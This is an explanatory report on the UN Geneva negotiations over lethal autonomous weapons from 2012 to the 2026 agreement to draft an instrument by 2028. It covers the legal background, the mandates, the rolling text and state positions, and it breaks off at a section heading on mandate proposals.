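# A treaty on autonomous weapons: the state of the negotiations and the groundwork still to be done

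## What an autonomous weapons treaty would govern

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without intervention by a human operator. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, while campaigners and newspapers prefer "killer robots". Since 2013 governments have discussed whether the world needs international rules on them, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ("the Convention"). States have already used this 1980 treaty to ban blinding lasers and restrict landmines.

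On 4 September 2026 the Convention's expert group adopted by consensus a report containing draft provisions for an instrument, according to the chair's statement in a UN transcript. On 21 November the Convention's 128 parties agreed to develop these provisions into a finished text by 2028. They left open whether that text will be legally binding, Farge reported for Reuters in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

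### An attack as a chain of steps

Soldiers who attack something first find an object, by eye or with a sensor. They then identify what it is, select it as the thing to strike now, and engage it, which means opening fire. Successive drafts of the rules under discussion in Geneva describe an autonomous weapon by the last three steps. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) refers to a combination of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Finding is not part of the test, so a radar that sweeps the sky by itself is not an autonomous weapon.

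Suppose an artillery officer has orders to stop enemy tanks from using a valley road. Ordinarily, a camera drone picks up a warm shape, and an analyst studies the picture and judges that the shape is a tank and not a combine harvester. The officer checks the surroundings, sees that the nearest house is 300 metres away, and chooses the tank as the target. A gun crew then fires, and at each step a person could have stopped the attack.

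The same officer might instead use a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until its sensors detect something to hit. Before launch, the officer sets a search area of ten square kilometres, a time limit of one hour and a target profile, meaning the set of sensed characteristics that triggers an attack (here, the heat and outline of a tank). Forty minutes later, a reading matches the profile and the munition dives. The officer decided to use force, and decided where, for how long and against what class of object. But nobody chose this particular vehicle, or checked whether it was the harvester, whether the crew had climbed out with their hands up, or whether a school bus had just pulled in behind it.

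So a person still makes the decision, but makes it earlier, and it covers more. How much that matters depends on the settings. An officer can foresee nearly everything the munition might meet over open sea in two minutes, but very little of what it might meet over a town in a day. If the software had instead shown the officer a marked image and waited for approval, a person would have made the selection, and the munition would not count as autonomous even if the officer looked at the image for only two seconds. Software of that kind is a decision-support system, and where to draw the line between it and an autonomous weapon is one of the things states disagree about when they try to define autonomous weapons.

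### The law that already applies

No treaty deals with autonomous weapons by name, but their users are still bound by international humanitarian law (IHL, or simply humanitarian law), which governs conduct in armed conflict. The expert group concluded in 2017 that this law applies fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones, according to Digital Watch's overview of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. States wrote down the main rules on attacks in 1977 in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which is separate from the Convention's own protocols. Three of those rules matter most here.

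The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Attackers may therefore target the tank on the valley road but not the harvester.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A tank that has broken down against the wall of a crowded clinic is still a military objective, but an officer may have no lawful way to bomb it.

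The rule of precautions requires attackers to take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. For example, an officer who sees a school bus approaching the target would wait for it to pass before attacking.

An object's appearance does not always show whether it is a military objective. Under the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, and a sensor can recognise a tank. A bridge meets it only if, for example, an enemy column will cross tonight. A sensor can recognise the bridge, but cannot tell from its shape or temperature whether the column will cross.

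Humanitarian law also rules out some weapons altogether. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I (reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*) prohibits attacks with any means of combat that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A munition that struck at random would therefore be unlawful even without a new treaty. Munitions that perform well in a desert but badly in a suburb are harder cases.

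All these duties fall on people. The expert group's chair, summarising the 2020 session, listed among the points on which states might agree that humanitarian law puts obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". The officer in the valley must therefore still make the three judgements, but must now make them at launch, for every attack that might happen inside the search area during the next hour. A government cannot escape the duty of precautions by staying out of the 1977 protocol. Diakonia, a Swedish organisation that teaches humanitarian law, notes that the duty also appears as Rule 15 in the Red Cross study of customary law, which binds states through general practice rather than signature.

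### How the Convention is built

States concluded the Convention on 10 October 1980, and it came into force on 2 December 1983, according to the UN Treaty Collection. It is a framework treaty. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the main text contains general provisions on joining, reviewing and adding to the treaty, while the bans and restrictions are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon. The numbers of parties below come from UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025.

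| Protocol | Adopted | Content | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect | 121 |
| II (amended) | 1996 | Restricts mines, booby traps and similar devices | 107 |
| III | 1980 | Bans the use of incendiary weapons against civilians | 117 |
| IV | 1995 | Bans lasers designed to blind permanently | 111 |
| V | 2003 | Requires parties to reduce the danger from unexploded and abandoned munitions | 99 |

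The amended mines protocol is the closest thing to a precedent for the officer's settings. It forbids mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves, unless the party using them keeps them inside a fenced, marked and monitored area. This limits where and for how long a device may stay armed against victims nobody has chosen.

Under the Convention's text, a state that joins must accept at least two of its protocols and may accept others at any time. Any party may propose a new protocol, including one on autonomous weapons. The parties adopt protocols by consensus, so a single objection can stop one. Once adopted, a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia or the United States could therefore block a protocol on autonomous weapons for everyone, or allow its adoption and decline to be bound by it.

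The parties must reach consensus on procedure as well as substance. In November 2024 they had to hold their annual meeting informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers. Varella, a campaigner, presents this as obstruction in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

Besides these annual meetings, the parties hold a review conference about every five years. The Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, made the decision on the mandate to 2028. The Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), which the parties set up in 2016, does the detailed work. Every party may attend, and so may other states, international organisations and campaign groups, but only the parties can give or withhold consensus. According to a UN transcript, Nigeria, which signed the Convention in 1982 but never ratified it,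 spoke as an observer in support of the draft description of an autonomous weapon.

The parties to the Convention include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine. Iran, Syria, Libya, Yemen and North Korea are not parties, and Sudan and Egypt signed in 1981 but have not ratified it. These absences matter because Sudan and the Middle East are among the places where Farge reports alarm about the use of autonomous weapons. In 2001 the parties amended the Convention to extend it and its protocols to civil wars, but only 90 states have accepted the amendment. Drafters of a new protocol will therefore want to state explicitly that it applies in civil wars.

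### Treaty, declaration, policy

A protocol is a treaty, so a state that accepts it has legal obligations to the other parties. Those obligations remain in force after a change of government, and the state is legally responsible for any breach. A political declaration is a joint public promise. Governments can agree on one faster because no parliament has to ratify it, but a government that breaks it loses credibility without violating any law. A national policy is a government's instruction to its own forces. It can be stricter and far more detailed than anything 128 states would sign, but the same government can rewrite it the next year without consulting anyone.

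If a treaty barred munitions from searching for targets for more than an hour, other parties would have a legal complaint against an army that let its munitions search for three. If the limit were only in a declaration, they could protest but would have no legal complaint. If it were only in the army's own manual, they might never learn that it existed.

The expert group has considered both binding and non-binding options for years. Digital Watch lists a treaty with prohibitions and obligations, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, and no further measures. The chair's 2020 summary noted that these options do not necessarily exclude one another. The parties' November 2026 decision used the word "instrument", which covers both a treaty and a declaration. This ambiguity is a large part of why all the parties could accept the term.

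### Who wants what

Farge counts around 100 governments in favour of binding rules, with large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gives a similar count. That would be enough support to adopt a text by vote, but the negotiations require consensus. The count is therefore mainly useful for estimating how many states might join a treaty made elsewhere, a possibility some observers already raise.

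States have given the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) the task of protecting victims of war, and its legal views carry unusual weight in Geneva. In 2023, its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Delegates were still repeating that appeal two years later, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. In a working paper for the expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks but not bridges.

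Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, campaigns for a treaty. Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses in wars and elsewhere, also wants one. Shortly before the Review Conference, it warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

### The argument over new rules

Supporters of new rules argue first that these weapons are unpredictable. Burkhalter's article for the Swiss broadcaster's international service, *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, reports that the UN and the ICRC fear the systems may be unable to tell a combatant from a protected person in real time. Better sensors would help in the harvester case but much less in the bus case, where the munition works as designed but the surroundings have changed since the officer last looked.

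Proportionality requires weighing a military gain against civilian lives, two things with no common unit. Many people think that only a person can make this judgement, or that only a person should. Those who hold the second, moral view would object even to a machine that never made an error in selecting human targets.

Accountability is a more mixed case. The expert group's 2022 report affirms that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act, including those that involve autonomous weapons, so a government cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software. Any gap in accountability would concern individuals. Criminal liability for a war crime generally depends on what a person intended or knew, and the officer may not have known about the bus, while the programmer knew even less.

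Supporters also fear that the weapons will spread to armed groups. A treaty among states can help prevent this by banning transfers, as the laser protocol already does for transfers to any "State or non-State entity". It would do less to stop a group from building its own weapon from commercial drones and software.

Opponents answer that humanitarian law is already clear enough and applies in full. This reply has two versions, which are hard to reconcile. In the first, existing law already requires human judgement in attacks; the expert group itself concluded in 2019 that such judgement is essential to ensure lawful use. In that case, a treaty saying so would require little change from a law-abiding army and would settle the point for everyone else. In the second, which some military lawyers defend, the rules on precautions prescribe an analysis but don't specify who or what must perform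 it, so a machine might one day do it as well as an officer or better. If that is right, existing law permits much of what the treaty's supporters want to stop, and whether it "suffices" is no longer a legal question.

Campaigners tend to give too little credit to the hope that autonomous weapons will be more precise. A munition that homes in on a tank may well kill fewer bystanders than a barrage across the same stretch of road, and software does not fire out of panic or revenge. But the benefit depends on where the weapon is used, what it targets and how it has been tested, so it is a better argument for careful restrictions than for having none. An army may also strike more often if each strike kills fewer bystanders.

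A state that gives up autonomous weapons may face an enemy that has not. Cheating would be hard to spot, because the same aircraft can fly with an operator in the loop one day and without one the next. Supporters of a treaty can cite the 1995 laser protocol, with which states banned a weapon before anyone had used it, but the precedent is weaker than it looks because no army had to give up a weapon it was already fighting with. In November 2026, the director of Stop Killer Robots, Nicole van Rooijen, described autonomous weapons technology as "being deployed on the battlefield" in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

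## How the talks went from 2012 to 2025

Governments discussed autonomous weapons for ten years before they asked anyone to draft rules on them. The Convention's parties direct this work through mandates, their instructions to a meeting or group. They must agree on each mandate by consensus, so its wording is a fair guide to how far the most reluctant government was willing to go that year.

### Warnings and informal meetings, 2012–2016

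In 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons", meaning robots that select targets and fire on them with no human input or only limited supervision. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, warned that the matter might "quite literally, be taken out of human hands". He asked governments to declare national moratoriums and wanted a high-level panel to propose an international framework within a year.

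Governments responded with much less urgency. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Goussac (2025) suggest that this was because the warnings were about predicted technology, and the autonomous weapons that militaries already had, such as automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, had caused little public alarm.

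In 2013 the parties agreed, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, to hold an informal meeting of experts on "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Diplomats have kept most of that phrase in every mandate since. The wording lets a government take part without conceding that such weapons exist or need rules.

Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Their mandate did not specify what the discussions should lead to, as the Russian think tank PIR Center notes in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024). The chairs reported on the meetings under their own responsibility, so the reports were not binding on anyone.

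### The expert group and its eleven principles, 2017–2019

In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up the expert group to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". Governments would now have to agree on what the group reported. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records that the parties allotted the group ten days in 2017 under Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, but made the planned spring session conditional on funding. The group first met in November 2017. A week later the parties gave it another ten days for 2018, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017).

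The group's first lasting product was a list of guiding principles. It affirmed ten of them in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) and added an eleventh in 2019. Four have mattered most since:

- Humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, as the group had already concluded in 2017. Opponents of a treaty lean on this principle.
- People must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines".
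- The interaction between people and machines should ensure that the weapon's use is lawful, and the kind and degree of interaction may vary. The group added this principle in 2019, and delegates later built on it when they argued that the right amount of human control depends on context.
- A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

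The other principles cover matters such as hacking, acquisition by terrorists and peaceful uses of the technology. One is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the weapons. None of the eleven is binding, and their adoption left open whether to write a treaty. As early as 2018, some delegations had proposed a mandate to negotiate one.

Delegates finished the 2019 report at 03:08 on a Thursday in August. Ray Acheson of the campaign group Reaching Critical Will wrote in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (2019) that the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected most vocally to any mention of "human control", and accepted "consideration of the human element" instead. Austria, Brazil, South Africa and others tried to restore the stronger term but failed. France's position was odd, because its defence minister had said that year that France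 would not let machines escape "any form of human control".

The parties then gave the group two more years to consider, clarify and possibly develop "aspects of the normative and operational framework", a vague phrase that could cover a treaty, a training manual or many other measures.

### The attempt to get a negotiating mandate, 2021

That mandate ended with the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, and supporters of a treaty hoped to replace it with a mandate to negotiate. The pandemic had disrupted the group's work in 2020, but the group met for 20 days in 2021, more than in any previous year. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun describes in detail what went wrong.

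The chair, Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed that governments first record what they agreed on in a political declaration, then give the group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems".

India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far and wanted it to stay close to language already agreed, such as the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico answered that a declaration that only repeated the principles would ignore the progress made since. On the mandate, the United States and others insisted that the group should not prejudge the outcome. Some delegations feared that the word "instrument" implied a treaty. Russia wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

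Pecsteen appealed for "constructive ambiguity", but in the end the group agreed on only a few paragraphs, one of which recorded the lack of consensus. The material for the declaration became a chair's summary, which carries less weight than a declaration.

Many delegations mainly blamed Russia. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, jointly complained that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". The Review Conference settled for a compromise that disappointed most delegations. Under it, the group would consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group got ten days for 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

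### Two thin reports, 2022 and 2023

In 2022 eleven states, mostly Latin American, submitted a complete draft of a sixth protocol. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a set of principles and good practices instead, and China and Russia each submitted their own papers. The group's conclusions take up four paragraphs of the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The group listed the options, from a treaty to no further legal measures, but didn't choose one.

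By 2023, most states supported a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of the rest. The chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, circulated a draft report based on this approach nine days before that year's May session. Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* traces what happened to the draft, and the table below follows four of its provisions.

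| Damico's draft | Main objections | What the group adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons are those that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further intervention | China found the wording unclear; Russia said the group had not discussed it enough | No description |
| States must not use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and control as humanitarian law requires | Russia wanted to delete the sentence; the United States opposed proposals to strengthen it | States must not use a weapon that is incapable of lawful use |
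| Users must be able, where feasible, to interrupt or disable the weapon | The United States and the United Kingdom said existing law does not require this | "Control" is needed to uphold international law |
| States should ensure a responsible chain of command, training, and reporting and investigation of incidents | Russia called these matters for each state; India opposed the investigations | Training only |

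The report's main conclusion was that a weapon nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful to use. The campaign group Article 36 called this circular in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*. The ICRC was more favourable in its statement after the session, describing the report as a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limits that could form the basis for new rules, although those would have to be more specific. The next chair's draft had the same two tiers, which supports the ICRC's judgement.

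The group also had to recommend its next mandate but could not agree on one. The United States believed the existing mandate still left room for further work, while Austria, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Damico suggested that the group "develop a single set of measures", but the United States and a few others would not accept even that. The group left the question to the parties' annual meeting in November.

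### A mandate to write "elements"

At the start of that meeting, Russia objected to letting observers speak in formal session, so the parties never confirmed their rules of procedure and met informally for three days. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, write that delegates discussed the new mandate behind closed doors, partly after hours, when the UN had reportedly turned off the lights to save energy.

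The states still agreed on a mandate for the expert group. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2023), the group would formulate elements for an "instrument", "without prejudging its nature", along with "other possible measures". It would meet for ten days a year, preferably finish before the end of 2025, and report to the Seventh Review Conference.

Almost every phrase gave opponents of a treaty a way to avoid one. The word "instrument" had been contentious in 2021 because it implied a treaty, but "without prejudging its nature" left the form open. Russia had said in 2021 that it could support a manual or a compendium of existing law, and it could now help draft elements and still argue for something of that kind at the end. "Elements" are also less than a draft treaty, because they need not include the clauses on joining, amendment and entry into force that turn a list of rules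 into a legal text. "Other possible measures" allowed for an outcome with no instrument at all. Every government also kept its veto over each line and over what the parties did with the result.

For the first time, treaty supporters had an instruction to write text and a deadline for it. They also had some leverage, because two weeks earlier 164 states had voted in a General Assembly committee to take up the subject in New York, where decisions do not need consensus. That gave governments that preferred to keep the matter in Geneva a reason to let the expert group make some progress.

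The mandate's caveats let delegations, after years of arguing over whether to have a treaty, discuss what a rule should contain without first settling whether it would bind them. Varella and Acheson were right that the wording was "heavily caveated", but they thought it was meant to create an illusion of movement towards negotiations and underrated how a chair could use the caveats.

### The rolling text

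Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch diplomat, took the chair in 2024. He first sent governments a set of questions, and delegates at the March session worked from a compilation of the answers (Acheson 2024, *Red Flags of Automating Violence*). He then combined the answers, the March discussions and the group's earlier work into a single draft, the rolling text, and introduced it at the second session in August.

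Delegates go through the draft section by section and propose changes, then the chair issues a new version and they repeat the process. As chair, In den Bosch published one version in November 2024, reissued the first three sections on 5 and 6 March 2025, during the spring session, and had another version ready by December. He also held informal consultations between sessions. The text had five sections: a working description of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure compliance, and accountability.

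Damico had also written a single text, but delegates had five days to accept or cut it, and cutting was easier. By contrast, In den Bosch could leave a disputed sentence in place and return to it months later. In September 2026, he said his text had helped delegations to move "from political positioning to legal, military and technological consideration", according to an automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

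Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found growing support in 2025 for one of the chair's phrases, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". In 2019, four governments had kept the words "human control" out of the report. States still disagreed in 2025 about whether the law already requires such control or whether such control is only a good way to comply with it.

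On the last day of the September 2025 session, Brazil, on behalf of 42 states, read out a statement it had drafted with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland. The 42 states said that the rolling text, though unfinished, was a "sufficient basis" for negotiating an instrument, and that they were ready to move ahead within the Convention. They did not say whether the instrument should be binding.

The signatories, listed in a working paper from the United Nations (2025), include Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Mexico and 17 members of NATO, among them France and Germany. The list also counts Nigeria as a party to the Convention, though Nigeria has only signed it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not sign. Neither did the United Kingdom, although it has repeatedly called the Convention its preferred forum, as Article 36 pointed out in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states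 agree*. Other delegations replied that existing law was sufficient and that the group should stick to technical exchanges.

In September 2025 none of the three regional and political groups responsible could find a candidate to chair the parties' annual meeting. Uganda's deputy ambassador agreed to chair it on the understanding that it would last one day and deal only with procedure, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). There was no general debate, so the 42 states submitted their statement in writing.

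### Why it took so long

Campaigners mostly blame the consensus rule. In 2019 Acheson wrote that every state has "an absolute veto over each and every decision", and much in the record supports the complaint. A minority kept "human control" out of the 2019 and 2021 reports, although most delegations wanted it included. Russia did more than anyone to defeat the 2021 recommendations, and it held up the November 2023 meeting with a dispute over who could speak. The 2023 draft lost most of its content because a handful of governments objected.

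But the results varied under the same rule. The group agreed on eleven principles in 2019, almost nothing in 2022, and a full set of elements in September 2026. Different states also objected to different points. Canada and Israel joined the United States in opposing "human control" in 2021, China resisted the 2023 description of the weapons, and India opposed the investigation of incidents. Even without Russia, the others would still have cut much of the text.

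Supporters of new rules have also disagreed among themselves. When the ICRC pressed in 2021 for its limits on what autonomous weapons may target, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that such limits were legally feasible, and the Netherlands and Switzerland signed the complaint about vetoes that year. In 2025 India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and engage them. Panama, which had co-sponsored the draft protocol, sided with the United Kingdom against them. A majority vote could have settled such questions, but it would have left some of the treaty's likely members unhappy. Blanchard and Goussac, who interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group, found that governments' positions are more nuanced than the public argument over whether to have a treaty suggests.

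Some apparent disagreements about the content of rules are about whether to be legally bound by them. In 2023 the United States and the United Kingdom resisted a requirement that weapons be reliable, explainable and traceable, although both had adopted similar principles for their own forces. They argued that humanitarian law contains no such requirement. Austria and Mexico replied that the Convention exists to develop that law further. Better drafting cannot settle such a dispute, but negotiators can postpone it. The 2023 mandate did so, and the talks went better afterwards.

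The consensus rule also cannot explain why no treaty was made outside the Convention. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions left the Geneva talks and wrote their own treaties. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could have done the same, but Bruun and colleagues found in 2025 that most states still thought the Convention was the best forum. This is most likely because they wanted the main military powers to join the treaty, though a decade of talks had made little progress towards that. Bruun named ten states that warned in 2021 against regulating too early: Australia, France, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four years later, France was the only one of these ten among the 42.

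## What states agreed in 2026, and the mandate to 2028

In September 2025, 42 governments called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. They had a year to win over the rest. The expert group still had ten days of meetings under its mandate, five in March 2026 and five starting on 31 August. The parties would then have to decide at the Review Conference in November what to do with the result.

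### The last session of the expert group

In March delegates worked from the chair's text of 18 December 2025, which began with a reminder that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The chair, In den Bosch, issued another version on 5 June and turned it into a draft final report on 7 July, according to UNODA's list of the group's documents. On 31 August he suggested new wording for paragraph 25, which describes the weapons, and on 3 September he circulated a revised draft of the report.

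The group's last scheduled day was Friday 4 September. That afternoon In den Bosch called delegates back into formal session to record how the group understood paragraph 25, and Turkey read out a list of reservations, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Because the text was still unfinished, In den Bosch stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting overrun and still end on its official date, and asked everyone to return at 19:30. Delegates adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, Human Rights Watch reported, but the official date of adoption is 4 September.

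By then the text had lost several of its stronger provisions. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised a Washington Post report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The Post's account, based on documents and three informed people, was that American and Russian diplomats made large changes to the draft on the final day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off and no campaigners present. Each of the two countries had brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reports that the revisions were made in the last 15 hours of the talks.

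These accounts all go back to one newspaper investigation, but Austria's remarks in an open meeting the following week support the main point. Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

### What the final text lost

The table compares the December rolling text with the report on the points that Human Rights Watch and the Washington Post listed as deletions.

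| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in "design, development, and use" | No reference to design or development |
| Ethics | The chain of command gives "due regard" to ethical considerations | No reference |
| Applicable law | Human judgement and control ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
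| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | No reference | No reference |
| Human review | A person assesses legal obligations, particularly as regards the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets | No requirement that a person review targets identified by AI before a strike |

The phrase in the fourth row, which American and Russian diplomats struck out in September, required weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. In January 2026 some participants in the chair's consultations had already complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from the December text, according to Reaching Critical Will. So at least the language on predictability and reliability must have returned to the draft during 2026, before supporters of stricter rules lost it again.

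In den Bosch told the parties that the report's measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The officer on the valley road must therefore still know what the munition is likely to do on this terrain and in this weather. A duty to use only reliable weapons would have gone further, because an officer can know that a munition picks the wrong vehicle one time in ten and still meet the requirement to understand it.

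Design matters for a similar reason. If engineers leave out a way to call off the munition, the officer cannot add one at launch. But the report does address what happens before a weapon reaches the battlefield. The December draft included legal reviews of new weapons among the things states "should" carry out. By the afternoon of 4 September, the corresponding paragraph, 37, used "must", as Turkey's statement shows. This change went in the opposite direction from the cuts, and campaigners' accounts of the session tend to overlook it.

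Human Rights Watch (2026) had welcomed the phrase "with applicable international law, in particular IHL" in the chair's late revisions because it also covered human rights law. The final report is narrower. In den Bosch's own summary referred to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could still include human rights law for states that accept that it continues to apply in wartime. Under either wording, the control provisions would do little to restrain a police force that used an autonomous weapon outside an armed conflict.

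The deleted requirement for human review is the hardest to interpret. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes it as a requirement for humans to review targets that AI has selected. Read literally, that would have banned autonomous weapons, because a weapon is not autonomous if a person reviews every target before the strike. Governments that defend these weapons are unlikely to have accepted such a ban for long. The provision may instead have developed from the December text's "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which an officer could make before launch.

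Domestic policy may also help explain the American position. Tan reports that several of the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, including its reliance on human judgement to check the systems. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of that directive within 90 days, but by late September the government had not published one. American diplomats may have wanted to avoid promising other countries something that the Pentagon was about to drop. However, they had also resisted similar wording in 2023, when the directive was new.

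A good deal survived. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article from a Japanese news site, lists the measures that the report sets out for states:

- operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- put appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area;
- make it possible to stop or neutralise a weapon where feasible;
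- act against bias in data and AI models, and against people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

The report also states that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. It follows the order of the rolling text.

### The same report, read by the chair, Austria and Turkey

The expert group recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and that it decide by consensus how the group should continue its work. About a week after the adoption, In den Bosch presented both recommendations to the Preparatory Committee, which prepared the conference.

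He called the elements "a monumental result". The group had spent 30 days in formal meetings on them over three years. In the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that every delegation felt it had made hard concessions, but insisted that "this is not a loss". He argued that the text was valuable for who had accepted it as well as for what it contained, and that the work would continue from a stronger position than ever before.

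Austria's delegate found the level of ambition "quite below our expectations", but called the common understanding on core elements "no minor feat". Austria wanted a decision in November to negotiate a protocol. The delegate argued that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the points on which the group had got stuck in its last week.

Russia's delegate welcomed the same report for different reasons. Russia still saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, thought states should choose their own forms of human control, and wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". The United Kingdom spoke of a significant milestone and China spoke of the continuous development of rules, but neither asked for negotiations on a protocol.

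Turkey had been the most precise. Before the adoption, its delegate put the following understandings on record:

- The elements create no new legal obligations. Where the text uses "must", it reflects duties that a state already has, and Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I.
- Turkey does not accept that these provisions reflect customary law that would bind it anyway.
- The references to control and human judgement set no new standard, and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.
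- Nothing in the report limits legitimate research and industry or obliges anyone to share source code or training data.
- The group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, or the basis for one.

In den Bosch agreed to have the statement recorded. It does not bind other governments in how they read the report, but it is useful to anyone drafting the next text because it shows how a government can accept nearly every sentence and still concede almost nothing. If the group turned the elements into a protocol word for word, Turkey would object to having a protocol at all, not to its wording.

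Delegations that agreed on the words may not have meant the same thing by them. In a piece on paragraph 25, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the report "a significant diplomatic breakthrough" but expects the questions it left open to return in any negotiations. The ICRC (2026) had wanted less room for such disputes, and in August it urged delegates not to weaken paragraph 25 or the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft. It later complained that the final report left out a widely supported ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, as 日本時事新聞 notes.

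### How many states wanted to negotiate

Support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text grew while the text was getting weaker. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), over 40 states favoured such negotiations at the start of the March session, and over 70 did by the end of that week. A group of African states accounted for part of the increase. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) also counted over 70, of which 66 were parties to the Convention.

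By the end of the September session, the campaign's count had reached 76, including 70 parties. Human Rights Watch, which reported these figures, pointed out that 70 is a majority of the Convention's 128 parties, though a majority cannot make decisions under the consensus rule.

In November, halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots announced that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument. That was 22 more than in the previous count two months earlier, but the two counts measure different things, so the increase does not show that 22 governments changed their minds. The new count covered states that wanted a treaty, while the earlier ones covered states willing to move to negotiations, at first specifically on the basis of the rolling text. The 42 states whose statement started the series had not said whether the result should be binding. A government that wants a treaty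 may still dislike this draft, and one that accepts the draft may be undecided about its legal form.

All these figures come from organisations that campaign for a treaty, but they are still good evidence that most parties were ready to go further than the September report.

### Four proposals for a mandate

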